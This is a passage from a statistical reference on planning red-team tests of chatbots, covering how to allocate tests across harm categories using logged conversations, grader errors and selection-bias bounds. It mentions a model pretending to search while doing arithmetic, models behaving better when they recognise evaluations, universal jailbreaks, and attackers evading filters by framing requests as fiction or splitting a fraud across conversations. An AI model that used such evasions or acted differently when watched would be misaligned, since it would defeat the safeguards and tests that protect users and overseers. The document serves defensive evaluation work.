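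For yes-or-no results, though, most of the danger comes from variance estimates of exactly zero. With 100 pilot results per category, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is about 0.1 and the largest is about 0.5, so if both categories show some variation, the split between them can be no more uneven than 17/83. Suppose two categories both have a true failure rate of 5% and the log has 50 prompts from each. In 14% of such logs, exactly one category shows no failures and gets no tests. When both show some failures, the plug-in rule's variance is on average only about 3% higher than an equal split's.

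Yamin's simulations, based on four published field experiments, show the same failure at realistic sizes. In six of the nine designs, at least one of 500 simulated pilots of 30 people left a group with no observations. In a design based on a study of whether employers called back job applicants, a yes-or-no outcome like a failed test, the problem persisted with pilots of 100. With pilots of 250, the plug-in rule's variance in that design was 1.14% above the minimum, against 0.84% for an equal split. The plug-in rule did better than the equal split only when the pilot reached 500.

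### Smoothing and trimming

The simplest repair for a zero count is to pretend that the log contained a little more data. Jeffreys smoothing adds half a failure and half a success, so K failures in N prompts give an estimated rate of

(K + ½)/(N + 1).

The smoothed rate is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior belief about the rate. If the prior is equivalent to α failures and β successes, then r failures in n trials give an estimate of (r + α)/(n + α + β). Jeffreys smoothing sets both α and β to ½. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form to estimate how often models refuse harmful requests.

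Smoothing guarantees every category some tests, but when a category has no logged failures, the number of tests it gets depends only on the sample size. The following table assumes that the log contains no fraud failures and that the other four categories have the standard deviations from the earlier example. Using fraud's true failure rate of 1%, the Neyman allocation would give fraud 86 of the 1,000 tests.

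| Fraud prompts graded, none failed | Smoothed rate | Standard deviation | Fraud tests | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.152 | 126 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.070 | 62 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.022 | 21 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 7 | practically none |

The allocations in the first two rows are sensible because a small sample provides little evidence about fraud, and the developer keeps a reasonable number of tests for it. In the last two rows, the log provides strong evidence that ordinary users rarely get harmful replies about fraud, so the allocation for fraud falls almost to zero. If attackers succeed 1% of the time, seven tests will probably find nothing. Smoothing doesn't prevent this because it corrects only for small samples, not for differences between ordinary users' prompts and attackers' prompts.

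Smoothing also cannot supply missing information. Williams and colleagues tried to predict GPT-5.4's rate of extremist content in ordinary traffic from OpenAI's set of hard prompts, on which three earlier models had produced no failures. Smoothing allowed them to calculate a rate, but they predicted 0.1 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 4.6.

Trimming adjusts the allocation instead of the estimates. The developer sets a minimum share for each category and raises any smaller share to that level. With two equally weighted categories and a minimum share τ, the variance is at most 1/(2τ) times that of an equal split. A 10% minimum therefore limits it to five times the equal-split variance, and a 1% minimum limits it to fifty times.

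Yamin objects that the developer must choose the minimum share, τ, before seeing how good the pilot is. A low minimum gives little protection when the pilot is bad, and a high one can force the allocation away from the best split when the pilot is good. For example, the best split for categories with failure rates of 1% and 20% is about 20/80, so a minimum of 30% raises the variance by 5% even if both rates are known from the log beyond doubt. In Yamin's simulations with pilots of 30, trimming removed the infinite losses but left substantial ones. Better rules adjust the protection to how much the pilot has narrowed down the failure rates.

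### When most flags are mistakes

So far we have assumed that every flagged reply is a real failure. Suppose instead that 10 of 100,000 replies are harmful, a true rate of 0.01%, and that the grader flags all 10, along with 0.1% of the harmless replies. It will then flag about 100 harmless replies, so 91% of its flags are mistakes. The measured rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true one, and the estimated standard deviation is 3.3 times too large. Missed failures matter much less here, because a grader that caught only half the harmful replies would flag 105 replies instead of 110.

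If the grader made such mistakes equally often in every category, the measured rates of the rarest categories would all be close to the false-positive rate, and their allocations would become nearly equal. The problem is worse if the grader is stricter in one category than in another, because tests would then move towards the category where it makes the most mistakes.

Sorting before grading removes many false flags. Suppose there were 1,000 fraud prompts, and all 10 harmful replies answered them. Grading only the replies to those prompts would produce 10 correct flags and one false one. The real number of false flags would probably be higher, because Dobi and colleagues report that false positives are usually borderline material close to what the policy prohibits, and the fraud prompts would contain most of it. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies there, about half its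 flags would be mistakes. The developer would also miss any harmful reply to a fraud prompt that the sorting step had put in another category.

A standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for automated graders, uses replies that people have also labelled. If m is the measured rate, f the false-positive rate and r the share of real failures that the grader catches, the corrected rate is

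(m − f)/(r − f).

In the example this is (0.11% − 0.1%)/(1 − 0.001), which returns the true 0.01% only because f is known exactly. If people checked 1,000 harmless replies to estimate f, they would expect to find one false flag, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true failure rate. Reducing that error to half the failure rate would take about 400,000 checked replies. The corrected rate can also be negative, in which case the standard deviation can't be computed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close together, which means the grader barely distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones.

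If the developer will report the grader's verdicts from the main tests unchanged, the uncorrected rate is the right one for planning, because the results will vary as those verdicts do, false flags included. If people will check the verdicts, the developer needs the corrected rate. Changing graders between the log and the tests can also change the estimates considerably. On one Pinterest policy, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher.

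People can also check a sample of the log directly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model grade everything and people grade a random sample, then using the human grades to correct the model's average. If the model's ratings predict 70% of the variation in human ratings, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. The method saves very few human reviews when failures are rare. In the example with 110 flags, the grader's verdicts predict only 9% of the variation, so by Kim's formula they could reduce the number of human reviews by at most 9% if the developer spread the reviews evenly over the log.

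Having people read all 110 flagged replies takes much less work and would identify the 10 real failures. The developer then uses the flags the way Pinterest uses its risk scores, to decide where to look, while people decide what counts as a failure.

Reading the flags does not help if the grader misses the failures altogether. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated graders for agents that handle transactions, describes a case in which the grader flagged nothing and notes that no correction can recover the true rate without any flags. The developer should also have people read some unflagged replies in each category. If 1% of those replies were failures, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure.

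## Why failure rates in logs differ from failure rates under attack

Even if every logged reply is graded correctly, a log gives the failure rate only for the people who used the product, with the filters running at the time, in the conversations the company kept. A red team sends different prompts, usually to a newer model and sometimes with the filters off. Each of these differences can change a category's failure rate, and the changes distort the allocation most when they are larger in some categories than in others.

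### Users' intent and skill

A category's failure rate in the log is an average over a few skilled attackers and everyone else. If attackers send a share a of the prompts and succeed at rate p_a, while other users get harmful replies at rate p_o, then

log rate = a·p_a + (1 − a)·p_o.

Suppose attackers send 1% of the prompts in each of two categories, harassment and fraud, and succeed 20% of the time in both. Other users get a harassing reply 1% of the time, because a request for a cruel joke may be enough to produce one, but they get help with fraud only 0.01% of the time. The failure rates in the log are then 1.2% for harassment and 0.2% for fraud, and the Neyman formula would split the tests about 70/30. The best split is 50/50, because attackers succeed equally often in both categories, and using the 70/30 split instead raises the variance by 20%.

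This bias usually makes the failure rate in logs too low, especially in categories where it takes skill to get a harmful answer. Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot may be one exception, because it can develop over weeks of sincere conversation, which a red team working through a list of attacks might never reproduce.

An attacker's skill can greatly affect the failure rate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are prompts that get past the safeguards on many prohibited requests, often within hours. But the testers could see the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which a real attacker could not.

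### Filters, bans and stricter treatment

A chatbot company may run filters that stop a harmful reply before the user sees it. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those messages and blocks the most dangerous replies. The failure rate depends on whether the tester attacks the model alone or the whole product. With blocking switched off, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak let an attacker complete 83% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The rate fell to 10% with the safeguards on, and to zero after OpenAI strengthened them against this attack. The standard deviations for those three rates are 0.38, 0.30 and 0.

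If the log comes from the filtered product and the red team attacks the bare model, the logged failure rate will be too low in the categories the filters cover. This mismatch can easily happen, since OpenAI runs its published tests on difficult prompts without the filters. The developer can remove it by replaying the logged prompts, including the blocked ones, on the same system the red team will attack.

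Replay cannot recover attempts that nobody made. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help, which can stop persistent attackers before they learn what works. Suppose attackers succeed in 2% of their first five attempts and 20% of their next twenty. Their success rate over all 25 attempts would be about 16%, but if they are banned after the fifth, the logged rate will be 2%. OpenAI also lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, so some later attempts may be in another model's log.

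Stricter treatment of suspicious users can reverse the bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A log mostly from unflagged users would then overstate how often a flagged attacker succeeds. It would be a better guide to an attacker with a new account, so the red team has to decide which kind of attacker it is imitating.

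### When people review only flagged conversations

Many companies check only the conversations that a filter has flagged. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. Courts studying bail have the same problem, since they can see whether a defendant would offend before trial only if a judge released that defendant.

In OpenAI's tests on difficult examples, the full monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. If both subjects had the same number of harmful conversations, cybersecurity would appear to have 15% fewer, and its estimated standard deviation would be about 8% too low relative to biology's, which would hardly affect the allocation.

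The error is larger when the filter misses failures on the kinds of prompt that attackers prefer. Suppose a log has 10,000 fraud prompts, 400 of which disguise the request as fiction. The model gives 60 harmful replies to plain prompts and 40 to disguised ones. The filter flags 90% of the harmful replies to plain prompts but only 10% of those to disguised prompts, so reviewers find 54 and 4 failures respectively. The measured failure rate for all fraud prompts is 0.58% instead of 1%. For disguised prompts it is 1% instead of 10%, so the estimated standard deviation is about a third of its true value. Neyman allocation would therefore give a red team that relies on disguises far too few fraud tests.

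Selective review can also make a rate too high. If the reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and the developer divides the 58 failures by 500, the failure rate for fraud is 11.6%. A random sample of unflagged replies corrects both errors, provided it includes enough disguised prompts.

### Conversations missing for privacy reasons

Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats and conversations from users who refused to let the company use their data. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose either option, so these exclusions probably removed a larger share of attackers than of ordinary users and made the log's failure rate too low. Leaving out business accounts may have raised the rate, if employees mostly ask harmless questions. The log also lacks attacks hidden in uploaded documents.

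OpenAI also removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts. This protects users, but it hides attacks spread over several conversations. Someone who asks for one harmless-looking step of a fraud in each of five conversations will look like five people asking innocent questions.

### New models, new instructions and new habits

The direction of this bias is hard to predict because a new model can be safer or less safe than the old one. Training against attacks can change failure rates greatly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer and their standard deviation fell by a factor of four. A developer who relied on the earlier model's log would allocate far too many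 tests to this attack.

The company may also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, without releasing a new model. Users' habits also change with the news, the time of year or new features. If a jailbreak spreads online, the failure rate in one category could jump within days. Replaying old conversations with the new model and the current system prompt accounts for the company's changes, but not for changes in what people ask.

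### How well old conversations predict ordinary use

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much error remains after replay. They took conversations with an earlier model, kept the text up to a given point (the prefix), and had each new model write the next reply. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with those in the new model's real replies after release. They used 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven for harmful content and nine for misaligned behaviour.

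The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Across 60 category-model pairs, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common failures. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. In a Neyman allocation, an error of that size would change a category's estimated standard deviation by about 22%.

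A high correlation is easier to achieve than it may seem, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would carry over. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better than this assumption, but on average across the 20 categories it did not (p = 0.66), mainly because many rates had barely changed.

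When a harmful-content rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change more often than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts chosen for past failures. In the 13 such cases with results from both methods, simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism narrows simulation's advantage considerably, to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

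Simulation also estimated the rates themselves more accurately than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine harm categories (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, so it does not count this result as confirmation.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A planner who relied on the forecast would have given this category less than a quarter of the tests it needed relative to the other categories. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have produced an error of only about a factor of three.

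To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from GPT-5.4's real failure rate had to come from the replay environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same environment, so the difference between them came from the prefixes. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

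OpenAI seems to have improved the environment since then. In the GPT-5.6 card, a replay of GPT-5.5's conversations reproduced the real rates of harmful content with a median error of 1.2-fold. But the company had changed its method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. That release therefore adds no evidence about how well the forecasts work.

Rates also varied while the same model stayed in use, and for the typical category this variation between weeks was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of it. A developer who uses a log from a single week could mistake a temporary fluctuation for a lasting difference between categories, while a log covering many months may include habits that users have since dropped. The team used long periods and later concluded that more recent conversations might have worked better.

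### Using a public log instead

Outside testers usually can't access a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

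People who know that strangers may read their chats will probably avoid sensitive subjects. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, saw little reason to expect WildChat, a set of old, volunteered chats, to predict real failure rates. In their larger comparison, 95% of its predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

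### Why this does not settle how attacks will go

All these forecasts use ordinary users' conversations to predict what will happen with other ordinary users, usually a few months later. The small prefix error means that what people ask ChatGPT changed little between releases, but it does not measure how those people differ from attackers. Replay would also imitate an attacker poorly, because the stored messages cannot respond to the new model's refusals. The attackers in OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra read each answer and change their approach.

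The Challenging Prompts allow a rough comparison because they are much harder than ordinary traffic. Ranking the nine harm categories by failure rate in traffic and again by failure rate on these prompts gives a correlation between the two rankings of 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.58 for GPT-5.1, 0.40 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Logs therefore seem to contain some information about which categories fail more often on harder prompts. But with nine categories, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic, so the traffic rankings may well agree less with rankings under real attacks.

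OpenAI published both kinds of result for the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The table shows the share of failures for each model. The difficult tests are Challenging Prompts, except for mental health, where a simulated hostile user holds a long conversation with the model.

| | Simulated ordinary traffic | Difficult tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.05% → 0.07% | 5.6% → 5.2% |
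| Mental health | 0.03% → 0.02% | 18.0% → 0.9% |
| Gore | no significant change | 20.0% → 29.2% |

Mental health improved on both measures, but the standard deviation fell by less than a quarter in ordinary traffic and by about three quarters in the difficult test. A developer who updated the allocation from traffic alone would still give mental health about three times as many tests, relative to the other categories, as the difficult test results would justify.

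The gore result is less certain. All the published gore scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65 prompts and a rise from 13 failures to 19. That rise could be due to chance, although the two smaller GPT-5.6 models did even worse. Difficult tests can also show opposite changes. Self-harm failures fell from 8.3% to 5.5% on the Challenging Prompts but rose from 13.2% to 14.4% in conversations with simulated hostile users. The log cannot match both tests, so the developer has to define the red-team population before estimating how biased the log is.

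A more encouraging comparison comes from Sheahan and Carroll, who had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may pick up a general tendency to behave safely, but also that common, minor failures may dominate Petri's overall score. In either case, the result shows which models are safer overall, but to divide a test budget the developer needs to know in which categories a single model's results vary most.

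Red-team tests may also be biased, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real attacker. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as evaluations, and at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests. Red-team prompts that look artificial could therefore give failure rates that are too low, so if the logs and the tests disagree, the error may be in the tests.

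For some harms, the developer may care more about ordinary use than about attacks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, is not much worried that a determined user can extract hateful statements, so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice. On that view, the developer could estimate the failure rate for hate directly from the log, which already covers the relevant use, and keep the red-team tests for other categories. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where one skilled user who gets the model's help may do more damage than thousands of ordinary failures.

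## Bounding the bias from unmeasured differences

A log doesn't show how much its users differ from attackers, but a developer can assume a limit on the difference and work out the largest bias it could cause. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators via the Percentile Bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces it to an argument about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference. They had no data on the genes, but a factor of nine seemed too large to believe.

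### Two ways to limit hidden bias

Rosenbaum's 1987 model compares two people who match in everything the researchers recorded. Without hidden bias, both would have the same odds of treatment, meaning the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. The model lets their odds differ by a factor of at most Γ. If their probabilities of treatment are π₁ and π₂, then

1/Γ ≤ [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₂/(1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ.

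With Γ = 1, there is no hidden bias. With Γ = 2, if one woman has a 50% chance of taking hormones, another woman with the same recorded weight and education has a chance between 33% and 67%. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) expresses the model using a single unmeasured trait u, which ranges from 0 to 1 and adds γu to the log-odds, so that Γ = e^γ.

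The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 and Zhao and colleagues developed, compares each person with an average instead of with another person. Among people with the same recorded data, the model allows the odds of treatment for those who would have a particular outcome to differ from the group's overall odds by a factor of at most Λ.

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) compares Λ to a radius and Γ to a diameter. If everyone's odds are within a factor of Λ of the average, two people's odds can differ by a factor of up to Λ². If no two people's odds differ by more than a factor of Γ, nobody's odds can differ from the average by more than that factor, because the average lies between the extremes. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, therefore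 places the marginal model with limit Λ between Rosenbaum's model with Γ = Λ, which is stricter, and Rosenbaum's model with Γ = Λ², which is looser.

The difference matters when comparing published results. Zhao and colleagues applied both models to American survey data on fish and mercury. The finding that people who eat a lot of fish have more mercury in their blood held up to at least Λ = 2.72 in the marginal model and at least Γ = 7.39 in Rosenbaum's. The second figure is no more reassuring than the first, because Λ = 2.72 already lets two people's odds differ by a factor of up to 2.72 squared, or 7.39. Rosenman and Owen also use Γ for the limit in the marginal model, so the Γ of 1.2 in their simulated example lets two people's odds differ by a factor of up to 1.44.

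### From a limit to an interval

To estimate an average from people with unequal chances of treatment, statisticians weight each treated person by one over that chance, as Pinterest does with its sampled posts. Hidden bias makes the chances, and therefore the weights, uncertain, but Λ bounds each weight. Statisticians then look for the weights within those bounds that give the highest and lowest possible averages. This problem is called a linear fractional program because the weighted average is one linear function of the weights divided by another.

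The highest average is easy to compute. Zhao and colleagues prove that it comes from giving the largest allowed weight to every outcome above some cutoff and the smallest to every outcome below it, so a computer only has to sort the outcomes and try each cutoff. Suppose three treated people each had an estimated 50% chance of treatment, their outcomes were 0, 2 and 10, and Λ is 3. Their true chances lie between 25% and 75%, so one person's weight can be up to three times another's. The highest possible average is 32/5 = 6.4, from tripling only the weight of the 10. Tripling the weight of the 2 as well gives 36/7 = 5.1. The lowest possible average is 16/7 = 2.3, from tripling the weights of the 0 and the 2.

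This range accounts for hidden bias but not for sampling error, so Zhao and colleagues add the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, find the highest and lowest averages again, and repeat this many times. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lowest averages to the 95th percentile of the highest. In simulations with 200 people, these intervals failed to contain the true value 9% to 13% of the time when nobody's chance of being observed was extreme, close to the intended 10%. When some chances were near zero, they failed 14% to 34% of the time. This could be a problem for developers, because the prompts attackers favour may be very rare in a log.

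### From treatment to selection

Nobody in a chatbot log receives a treatment. The hidden bias is in which prompts reach the log, and Rosenman and Owen's limit does not cover it. They also assume equal average outcomes within a stratum. For red-teaming, this would mean that ordinary users' fraud prompts succeed as often as attackers' fraud prompts, but attackers try to make theirs succeed more often.

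Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, bound a population's average when each member's chance of entering the sample is unknown but lies between two stated limits. Their example was a sample of needles from a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut. Only the ratio of the two limits affects the answer, because doubling every member's chance leaves a weighted average unchanged. A developer could hardly estimate the chance that a given attack appears in a log, but may be able to say that one kind of prompt is at most ten times as over-represented as another.

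Within a category, a kind of prompt's over-representation is its share of the log divided by its share of the red-team population. The ratio bound R is the largest factor by which over-representation may differ between two prompts in the same category. In the earlier example of 10,000 fraud prompts, 4% disguised the request as fiction. If half of the red team's fraud prompts will do so, disguised prompts have an over-representation of 4/50 = 0.08 and plain ones 96/50 = 1.92, so R would have to be at least 1.92/0.08 = 24.

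The developer can record whether each prompt is disguised, though. The model failed on 0.625% of the plain prompts and 10% of the disguised ones, so the red team's half-and-half mixture gives a failure rate of 5.3%, compared with 1% in the log. R then has to cover only the differences among prompts that are all plain or all disguised. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) makes the same separation between recorded and unrecorded traits. Its example is an online health survey that recorded education and reached too few people without a college education. The survey may also have reached too few people who distrust health authorities, but it didn't record that trait. The paper's method lets recorded traits distort the sample by any amount and limits only the distortion that remains after accounting for them.

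For a yes-or-no result, the bound takes a few lines to derive. Let q be the failure rate in the log and p the failure rate in the red-team population. To make the log resemble the red-team population, weight each logged prompt by one over its over-representation. Let a be the average weight of the prompts that got harmful replies, and b the average weight of the others. The weighted share of failures is then proportional to qa and the share of non-failures to (1 − q)b, so

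p/(1 − p) = (a/b) · q/(1 − q).

No two weights differ by more than a factor of R, so a/b lies between 1/R and R. Therefore

(1/R) · q/(1 − q) ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ R · q/(1 − q).

The odds of failure under attack lie between the log's odds divided by R and the log's odds multiplied by R. They reach the upper end only if every failure comes from the most under-represented kind of prompt and every other reply from the most over-represented kind, so the bound can be very loose. In the fraud example, R = 24 would allow a failure rate of up to 19.5%, but the correct figure was 5.3%, because 60 of the 100 failures came from plain prompts. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, say that Aronow and Lee's intervals are often implausibly wide. They narrow the intervals with facts about the target population, such as the average of a recorded trait.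 A developer has such facts if the red team has already decided what share of its prompts will be disguised, in a foreign language or spread over several turns.

### From failure rates to standard deviations

Suppose the developer grades 10,000 logged harassment prompts, finds 200 failures, and assumes R = 4. The failure rate is 2% and the odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Dividing and multiplying the odds by 4 gives 0.0051 and 0.0816, which correspond to failure rates of 0.51% and 7.5%. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is 0.14 in the log and could be from 0.071 to 0.264 under attack.

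When failures are rare, the odds of failure nearly equal the failure rate, and the standard deviation is roughly the square root of that rate. Changing the odds by a factor of R therefore changes the standard deviation by a factor of about √R, which here is 2. This makes the allocation less sensitive to hidden bias than the failure rate is.

Converting the interval for p into one for the variance takes more care when failures are common because, as Rosenman and Owen point out, p(1 − p) rises until p reaches one half and then falls. If the whole interval lies below one half, its lower end gives the smallest variance and its upper end the largest. If it lies above one half, the reverse holds. If it crosses one half, the largest variance is 0.25, and the smallest is the lower of the variances at its two ends. The table uses R = 4 throughout.

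| Failure rate in the log | Possible rate under attack | Standard deviation in the log | Possible standard deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% to 0.40% | 0.032 | 0.016 to 0.063 |
| 2% | 0.51% to 7.5% | 0.14 | 0.071 to 0.264 |
| 30% | 9.7% to 63% | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 90% | 69% to 97% | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.46 |

At a logged rate of 30%, the standard deviation is already close to its maximum of 0.5, so it can hardly rise. Hidden bias changes the plan most in categories that look safe.

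For yes-or-no results, both ends of the interval increase with q, so the developer can account for sampling error by putting ordinary confidence limits for q into the formula instead of running the bootstrap. With 200 failures in 10,000 prompts, the 95% limits for q are 1.7% and 2.3%, which widens the range for p from 0.51–7.5% to 0.44–8.5%. A larger log would remove this extra width but could not narrow the range any further. With five categories, the developer should use 99% limits for each, so that all five hold at once at least 95% of the time.

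### What a ratio bound leaves out

The most serious gap is an attack that never appears in the log. Its over-representation is zero, so no finite R covers it. Sahoo and colleagues and Tudball and colleagues both assume there are no such attacks. A developer can sometimes account for them separately by estimating their share of the red-team population. Suppose a tenth of the red team's harassment prompts are of kinds missing from the log. The failure rate on those prompts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the upper end of the range for harassment rises from 7.5% to 0.9 × 7.5% + 10% = 16.8%.

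Logged prompts that no attacker would send also bias the estimated failure rate. If 90% of the logged fraud prompts are questions about how to recognise a scam, and none of them got a harmful reply, the failure rate on the other prompts is ten times the rate in the whole log. The developer should remove the irrelevant prompts before calculating the rate. If a classifier can't tell them apart from real attempts, the bound will hold only if R is very large.

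The derivation also lets the frequency of each prompt change while keeping its chance of failure fixed. If a new model refuses requests that the old one granted, reweighting the old replies cannot give the new failure rate. Replaying the logged prompts on the new model mostly solves this, but the grader may still make mistakes, which R does not account for. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) show in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* that separate limits for different biases can be multiplied. In a study of HIV and low weight in children, they multiplied a factor of 1.5 for who took part by about 1.5 for confounding, and concluded that the two biases together could inflate the result by a factor of at most 2.27. A developer who allows a factor of 4 for selection and 2 for grading errors would likewise have to allow a factor of 8 for rare failures, and about 2.8 for the standard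 deviation. This may be too cautious, because it assumes that both errors are in the same direction.

If the log contains no failures, the estimated odds of failure are zero, and multiplying them by R leaves them at zero. Zhao and colleagues' method also gives zero, because its estimate always stays between the smallest and largest observed outcomes. The bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample of 1,000 harmless replies contains only harmless replies.

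The developer therefore needs a sampling bound before applying R. If n randomly chosen prompts produced no failures, the 95% upper limit on the log's failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts this is 0.3%, and with R = 10 the failure rate under attack could be as high as 2.9%. For 10,000 prompts the limit is 0.03%. Smoothing gave fraud only seven tests in that case, which would be far too few if attackers succeeded 1% of the time. For such a log to be compatible with a 1% rate at that confidence level, R would have to be at least 34. The developer can at least ask whether that is plausible, which is hard to ask about an allocation of seven tests. With only one or two failures the bootstrap is unreliable too, and exact binomial limits are safer.

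### Bias that every category shares

R may need to be very large. In the earlier example, attackers sent 1% of the prompts and succeeded 20% of the time in both harassment and fraud. The logged failure rates were 1.2% for harassment and 0.2% for fraud, so the odds of failure under attack were 21 times the logged odds for harassment and 119 times for fraud. A developer who allowed for factors of that size in either direction would learn almost nothing from the log.

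Fortunately, much of the bias may cancel. Suppose failures are rare and the rate under attack is c times the logged rate in every category, so that p_k ≈ c·q_k. Then σ_k ≈ √c·√q_k, and category k's share of the tests is

w_k√c√q_k / Σ_j w_j√c√q_j = w_k√q_k / Σ_j w_j√q_j.

The factor c has disappeared, so the developer doesn't need to know it. For the five categories in the first table of this reference, suppose that all the logged failure rates were a tenth of the true ones. Allocating tests by the logged rates would give harassment 362 tests instead of the correct 346, violence 258 instead of 259, sexual content 183 instead of 188, self-harm 116 instead of 121, and fraud 82 instead of 86. The tenfold error raises the variance of the overall rate by about 0.1%.

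The biases for harassment and fraud share a factor of 21. Only the remaining factor of 119/21, or 5.7, distorts the allocation. Its square root, 2.4, is the ratio that produced the mistaken 70/30 split.

To use this in planning, the developer can write the odds under attack as the logged odds times c·d_k, where c is the same for every category and d_k lies between 1/D and D. Suppose the developer expects attackers to raise the odds by a factor between 5 and 20 in every category. Then c = 10 and D = 2. In the worst case, one category's standard deviation is √2 times too high and another's is √2 times too low, so their ratio is wrong by a factor of 2. Setting R = 20 in each category separately would allow one category's odds to be twenty times higher under attack and another's twenty times lower, so the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 20.

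The cancellation weakens once failures under attack become common, because the standard deviation cannot keep growing. If two categories have logged failure rates of 5% and 0.5%, and attacks multiply the odds of failure in both by 20, the rates become 51% and 9%. The logged rates give a 76/24 split of the tests, which puts too many in the category that fails more often. The best split is 63/37, and using the logged split instead raises the variance by about 8%.

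The cancellation also assumes that attackers gain roughly as much in one category as in another, which the developer can't confirm from the log. Filters, training and the skill each attack requires may differ between categories. The developer needs some outside evidence for D, just as for R.

### Choosing the limit

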